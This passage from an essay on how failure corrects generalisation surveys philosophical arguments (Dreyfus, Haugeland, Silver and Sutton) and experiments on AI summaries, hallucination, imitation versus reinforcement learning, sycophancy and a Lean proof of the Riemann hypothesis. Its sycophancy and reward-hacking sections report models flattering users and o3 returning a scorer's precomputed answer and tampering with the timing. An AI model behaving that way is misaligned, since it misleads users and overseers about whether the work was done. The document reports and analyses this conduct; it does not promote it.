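The argument holds whether or not the story is true. The photographs fitted "tank" and "sunny day" equally well, just as the stag's successes in the forest fitted two generalisations about glistening surfaces. Dreyfus and Dreyfus added that networks with different starting weights can give the same answers on every training case but completely different answers on new ones. They concluded that a network would need the size, structure and upbringing of a human brain to share our sense of appropriate generalisation. In the book, Dreyfus also argues that our bodies lead us to see symmetrical objects as similar. He thought we would call a machine stupid rather than original if it grouped objects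 by whether they had any red on them.

Dreyfus also saw that the networks of the time could not detect their own failures. A user had to notice them and supply better examples, and in a crisis such as the oil shortage of 1973 even the user might not know the right answers. He thought reinforcement learning was an improvement, because it requires only feedback from the world. But a programmer still had to write a rule for the reward. This is easy for a board game but very hard for most human affairs, in which we judge how we are doing by our needs, desires and emotions, without any rule. Dreyfus suspected that these depend on having a vulnerable body and growing up in a culture. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could build a device sufficiently like us to learn in our world.

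Later systems have overturned much of this. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and Silver and Sutton report that it discovered new strategies that changed how people play. It generalised differently from us, and players learned from it instead of calling it stupid. Language models picked up many human generalisations without having a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3, a model trained only on text, how a few colour names match the numerical codes that computers use for colours. The model then did well at giving the codes for other colour names. Human ratings have also removed the need to write a rule for the reward. These ratings depend on human needs and emotions, but the machine doesn't have to share them.

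Dreyfus was right that examples alone do not determine how to treat a new case. For example, tests will not reveal the mistaken rule about `rstrip` unless they include a name like report.txt. But having a body like ours is only one way a machine's generalisations can come to resemble ours, and training on a very large amount of human text has turned out to be another.

### Haugeland and Smith on caring

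The American philosopher John Haugeland put a related objection in five words that Epoché Magazine (2023) quotes: "Computers don't give a damn." He explained why this matters in an interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006). We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. A claim is about something only if that thing can make the claim right or wrong.
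2. Scientific claims meet this requirement because a theory allows only some of the results that an experiment could have.
3. When a result conflicts with a theory, scientists must care enough to resolve the conflict, and someone who did not care could not be a scientist.
4. Computers cannot care, because they cannot take responsibility for what they do.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and reserved "judgment" for thinking that answers to the world and is committed to getting it right. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies Haugeland's view to language models and argues that nothing can understand without caring in this way about getting the world right.

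In the third step, caring makes people go back to a conflict and change something. In pretraining, a mechanical procedure changes the model every time a prediction differs from the text, though the model presumably does not mind being wrong. Haugeland could reply that the engineers who set up the procedure do mind. That is true, but it means that failure can correct a system that does not care if someone else arranges it, and natural selection corrected the trusting fawns without anyone arranging it.

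The argument is stronger for conflicts nobody planned for. Suppose an agent's task is to count the files in a folder, and one of them is called "repor". The count will be right even if the agent ignores the odd name. A person who cared about the files would probably look into it. An agent may too, but only if its training has made it likely to look into oddities that don't affect its reward.

Haugeland's reason for the fourth step is less convincing. He said that people can choose whether to follow a rule, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. But a language model's program is a long series of calculations with the weights, and the computer can run it exactly as written while the model refuses a user's instruction. The system can therefore refuse some instructions even though the computer must run its program. Haugeland was right that refusing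 an instruction is a long way from taking responsibility, but he had not shown that no computer could take responsibility.

### Silver and Sutton on experience

Silver and Sutton ask where a machine that imitates people could get corrections that people have not already made. They suggest that a model trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world. A system that cannot do this, they argue, will become an "echo chamber" of what people already think. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton made a similar point in a lecture, using a video of an infant exploring its toys. The infant gains new knowledge through experience, which he said language models trained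 on human text and images still could not do.

One reply is that human text already records the results of human failures. The model does not have to damage a file, because thousands of programmers have done so and written about it. It does not have to climb the Puy de Dôme to learn that the mercury in a barometer falls with altitude. People, including scientists, also learn most of what they know from other people's accounts.

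This is a good reply where failure has corrected people, but a much weaker one where it has not. Farmers 5,000 years ago saw plenty of harvests fail, but harvests fail for many reasons, and the failures did not show that there were no spirits in the fields. A model that imitates present-day text inherits both sound generalisations about baking bread and untested ones about what the dead want. Even where people have found a mistake, the text may contain more copies of the mistake than of the correction, as in the 70 per cent example.

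Silver and Sutton therefore seem right about imitation on its own. But companies now also use reinforcement learning with checkable results, which supplies some of the experience Silver and Sutton ask for. AlphaProof, for example, could test proofs that no mathematician had tried. Silver and Sutton want to extend this kind of learning beyond mathematics and programming by basing rewards on measurements, such as a user's resting heart rate or a student's exam results.

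Such rewards correct a system's generalisations about whatever they measure. A teaching system rewarded for exam results will learn what raises them, but may keep a false view of what helps people speak Spanish. Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust the reward when this happens. The correction then depends partly on human judgement again, though users judge after seeing the consequences.

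### Functions tied to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière address a more basic doubt. If a model has only ever processed text, its internal states might be only about patterns in text, and so could not be wrong about files or uranium. They argue that a state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training or evolution selected it because it carries that information.

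They think the information can come indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Training text connects a model to uranium in a similar way. For selection, their argument relies mainly on human ratings. Raters reward true answers, so training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. Those states then have the function of tracking facts, and they misrepresent the world when they lead to a false answer.

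However, raters reward answers they believe to be true. If they generally accept `rstrip`, training favours whatever produces code they accept. The argument is stronger when raters look things up, and stronger still when a computer runs the program, because the result then depends on what the command does. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the link between a representation and the world is what needs explaining, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

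On this account, a body does not help by itself. In the SayCan project, researchers connected a language model to a robot, and the model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps. The researchers did not adjust the model's weights when the robot failed, so the failures could not shape the model's internal states. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

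One commenter on the post objected that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as temperature controllers, until they behave successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the comparison, because they do not claim that their conditions are enough for understanding or a mind. If they are right, a system that does not care about anything can have states that are wrong about the world. Haugeland's first step would then be true, but it would not support his claim that caring is necessary.

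### Whether failure matters to the system

People who disagree about machines often confuse whether failure changes a system with whether failure matters to it. Failure can matter to an animal without correcting it. The dogs that received shocks for jumping suffered, but the shocks did not correct them, and some jumped faster. A model trained by reinforcement learning seems to be in the opposite position, since each failure can change its weights, but we have no good reason to think that it minds.

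For failure to check a system's generalisations, it only has to change the system in the right way. The Rescorla-Wagner rule needs a prediction error and an associative strength to adjust, and natural selection works even if no animal notices that anything went wrong. Substitute tests work on claims that affect nobody's plans, and Peirce thought scientists were better at giving up their conclusions when they had nothing at stake. None of these accounts gives a reason to deny that failure can correct an artificial system.

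Bain's account is harder to apply to a model. A practical failure requires a goal. The stag's thirst gives it one, while a model's goal of passing tests comes from the company that set them. That goal is enough for us to say whether the model's attempt failed. But Bain thought that the strength of a first belief came from the strength of the creature's impulses, and nothing in a model clearly corresponds to an impulse. Whyte's version of success semantics has a similar problem, because it identifies a basic desire partly by what makes the desire go away. A reward makes a model's action more likely, but the model may have no craving for the reward to remove.

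Haugeland's account requires failure to matter to whoever fails. Davidson's requires a creature to understand that it may be wrong, which it could do without minding. Of the older accounts, Descartes's most clearly requires failure to matter, because it relies on people being careful when they expect to suffer for a mistake. Caplan's voter lacks that motive, and so does a released model, which loses nothing when a user's file disappears under the wrong name.

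But training can produce careful behaviour without this motive. If a model's programs pass their tests more often when it has first tried them on awkward file names, reinforcement learning will make it do this more often. The model would then check its work because checking was rewarded in the past, and it might do so more reliably than a person who is afraid of making a mistake. But it would have learned the habit on tasks that had tests, and the habit is itself a generalisation that may not extend to questions nobody can check.

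## What experiments show about generalisation in AI systems

People who ask a language model to summarise a scientific paper seldom compare the summary with the paper, so they rarely find out whether it claims too much. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers.

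### Summaries that go beyond their sources

Each model summarised up to 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and three also summarised 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary could broaden a conclusion. It could turn a result about the patients in a trial into what linguists call a *generic*, an unqualified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". It could present a past result as a standing fact by changing "the drug lowered blood pressure" to "the drug lowers blood pressure". Or it could turn a finding into a recommendation. They counted a summary as broader than its source if it contained at least one such claim and the source contained none. Two coders classified the texts, and a third, who did not know where the texts came from, agreed closely with them on a sample of 100.

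One trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, and left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this sort. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first when the researchers only asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

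| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee wondered whether the instruction works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test this. Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, so a language model can summarise research without this fault.

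Specialists had already summarised the 100 full articles for a medical newsletter. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. But these specialists were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

The scoring measures how broad a claim is, not whether it is true. A drug that lowered blood pressure in a trial will often keep lowering it afterwards, so some of the broader claims were probably correct. But anyone who asks for a summary wants to know what the study found, and the researchers may have limited their conclusion because their evidence didn't support a broader one.

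A follow-up suggests that later models also lean towards broad claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely conclusions from 18 studies applied, and asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions in 50 separate runs each. On a five-point scale, psychologists rated generic conclusions 0.32 points narrower than lay people did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than lay people did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. The researchers also asked how best to report a finding of medium strength. Only 6 per cent of people chose a generic such as "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 did so in 52 per cent of its answers. DeepSeek usually chose "this study suggests", as most people did. The models were not asked to write summaries, so the experiment does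 not show how often ChatGPT-5 overgeneralises when it summarises a paper.

### Why guessing pays

Models also state things that no source supports. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Birthdays are difficult for language models because nobody can generalise about them. A stag that has drunk from many brooks can expect water in the next, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help anyone work out another person's. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors about such facts even if the training text contained none. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing,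 who used the number of things that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked like this. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. For example, a model that is 10 per cent confident of a date has an expected score of 0.1 if it answers and 0 if it does not. Developers want their models to do well on these tests, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

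Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model answers with confidence p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so "I don't know" is the better response.

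| Confidence | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Training that scores answers only as right or wrong can correct a wrong date, because the right date would have scored more, but it cannot correct the habit of guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong guess. A penalty for wrong answers makes an unjustified guess score worse than "I don't know", so the habit of guessing can also fail and be corrected.

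This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less. The penalty would also help only if the model's confidence were a good guide to how often it is right. If developers used the penalty in training, it could make a model too cautious, because a model that had learned to decline a certain kind of question would get no feedback on the answers it withheld, much as players of the bee game learned nothing about the bees they avoided.

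### Imitation and reward

After pretraining, developers can train a model with reinforcement learning (RL) or by having it imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If failure is what corrects generalisations, we might expect RL to produce better ones. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by training the model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changing the rules.

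In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but in the test the instructions gave them the values 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions during training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had one version in words and one with images. The table shows success under the changed rules. For navigation, this is the share of correct steps.

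| Task | Before further training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, with images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Training by imitation made the model worse at every altered task, while reinforcement learning made it better, although the gains in the card game were small. The model also did better with reinforcement learning when it could retry several times after being told an answer was wrong. But the researchers always trained the model by imitation first, because otherwise its card-game answers were too long and disorganised to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore the performance of a model already trained too much by imitation.

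Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse after imitation training and found its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After imitation training, a Qwen model solved 98 per cent of familiar Sokoban puzzles, but none when the instructions renamed the moves, for example by using 1 for up. The researchers then gave the model the new names without telling it that the old ones still worked, and it succeeded 93 per cent of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the instructions that had never changed during training.

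During training, the rule "answer with up, down, left or right" and the rule "answer with the names in the instructions" always gave the same result, so the first, narrower rule never failed. In the same way, a stag in a forest where every glistening surface is water cannot learn there that some glistening surfaces are not. Lin and colleagues fixed this by choosing new names at random for each training example. The Qwen model then solved 84 to 92 per cent of puzzles with renamed moves. When the examples also included worked reasoning, it solved at least 97 per cent, compared with 55 to 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. On larger puzzles with two boxes, it solved 40 per cent after training on varied examples with reasoning and 10 per cent after reinforcement learning.

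This shows that imitation can produce good generalisations if the examples are varied enough to expose the bad ones. It does not show that results are unnecessary, because the imitating model copied reasoning that trial and error had already selected. That reasoning came from another model that had learned the same tasks by reinforcement learning, and the researchers discarded its wrong answers. Reinforcement learning was also a weak baseline in some of the tests. A Llama model trained that way solved only 43 per cent of even the familiar Sokoban puzzles.

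*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) disputed the advantage of reinforcement learning on broader tasks. The researchers trained two Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. For the older model, reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Training it to imitate one correct solution to each problem gave a lower score. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, and imitation did about as well when it also used eight. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning when a tenth of the examples came from a stronger model.

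About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions in the larger set had the wrong final answer, but including them still helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these contained correct steps. They also found that larger sets included more of the rarer solution methods, and that the model later used these methods in other subjects. This is evidence that a model can improve without discarding every failed attempt. Still, the other nine tenths of the best mixture came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, so here too the imitating model learned partly from another model's trial and error.

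Researchers have not settled the wider question, and the title of the original study by Chu and colleagues now looks too strong. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained their model without long worked reasoning, and that conditions vary a good deal between such comparisons. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has the advantage in models that process images, and tries to close the gap by selecting the training data.

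### When the wrong thing counts as success

In the card game, the false rule survived because it happened to give right answers. Training can also reward wrong answers, as with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If training rewards approval, a reply that flatters a mistaken user may receive a higher reward than an accurate one.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model that gave them more. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at a colleague may therefore prefer a reply that says they were, even if another would help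 them more. The study did not establish how the models became sycophantic, but it shows why ratings from the people who ask for advice are a poor way to correct the models. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that something similar encourages models to overgeneralise, because raters may prefer answers that sound confident and apply to everyone.

In *reward hacking*, a model passes a test without doing the task that the test was meant to measure. This is possible in programming tasks because the test is often another program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did this in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and interfered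 with the timing. On a broader set of tasks, o3 reward hacked in less than 1 per cent of its attempts. METR attributed the difference to the model usually being able to read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

Both problems arise because an action can succeed even when the answer is false or the task is unfinished. In reward hacking, though, the model need not be mistaken about anything. When METR asked o3 whether users wanted this sort of behaviour, it consistently answered no. A model trained on such tests could correctly learn that tampering with the timer raises its score. Success and failure would then correct its generalisations well, but those generalisations would be about how to get a high score rather than how to write a fast program.

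Developers can make reward hacking harder by hiding the scoring program. They can make sycophancy less rewarding by asking raters to check facts before judging an answer. But a model may still find a way to pass that nobody has thought of.

### Right explanations and successful actions

A model can also do a task properly but be wrong about why its method worked. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had a language model adjust a program's settings over ten rounds and give a reason for each change. One task was to make code run faster by adjusting the compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. The other was to improve the training of a neural network.

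An action counted as a success if the result improved, and an explanation counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as the model had predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler test, the model tried to speed up the code by reducing how often the machine failed to find data in its fast memory. The code ran at most 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of these failures hardly changed, so the speedup must have come from something else. In a neural network test, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error score from 0.77 to 1.17.

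Chacón Sartori suggests that the compiler's measurements give little information about what the machine is doing, so the model relies on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work. With the neural network, the model can see directly from the measurements what has gone wrong, but not which remedy will help. The two tasks also differ in other ways, such as how many settings the model could choose from, and Chacón Sartori admits that the experiment cannot separate these causes. The scoring of explanations is also imprecise, because a measurement can change as predicted for some other reason. Where the gains in speed are as small as 1 per cent, some successes may have been luck.

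Even with these limits, the compiler results illustrate why success is weak evidence for an explanation. The model was like the traveller who reached the café because two errors cancelled out. If developers rewarded only faster code, training would strengthen the model's choice of settings without correcting its explanation of why they worked.

### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check the explanation itself. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann hypothesised that a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some well-understood cases. Computers had confirmed this for the first ten trillion of these zeros, but a claim can hold for hundreds of millions of numbers and then fail, as Pólya's did.

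On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need to check a proof repeatedly by hand. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and the steps already proved. When the kernel rejects a step, the author knows which one to repair, whereas a physicist whose prediction fails may have many assumptions that could be at fault.

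When a checking program rejects a proof, that argument fails, but the claim may still be true. An accepted proof establishes the claim for every case, including those nobody will ever examine, as long as the formal statement expresses the intended claim and the program has no errors.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's proof, as part of Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement and had not proved something easier by mistake. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contained no hidden assumptions.

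To guard against errors in the kernel, people checked the proof with several other programs, some of them written in different programming languages, and all of them accepted it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They worked from a copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing in the original files could interfere with them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after Alpöge released it.

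The proof could be checked without anyone understanding the whole argument, and Alpöge himself said that he was presenting it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. A single invalid step would have made the proof fail, even though the hypothesis covers infinitely many cases and nobody would have suffered any practical harm if it had been false. Nobody can check in this way whether dulaglutide is safe and effective, because no set of axioms determines what the drug will do for patients outside the trial.
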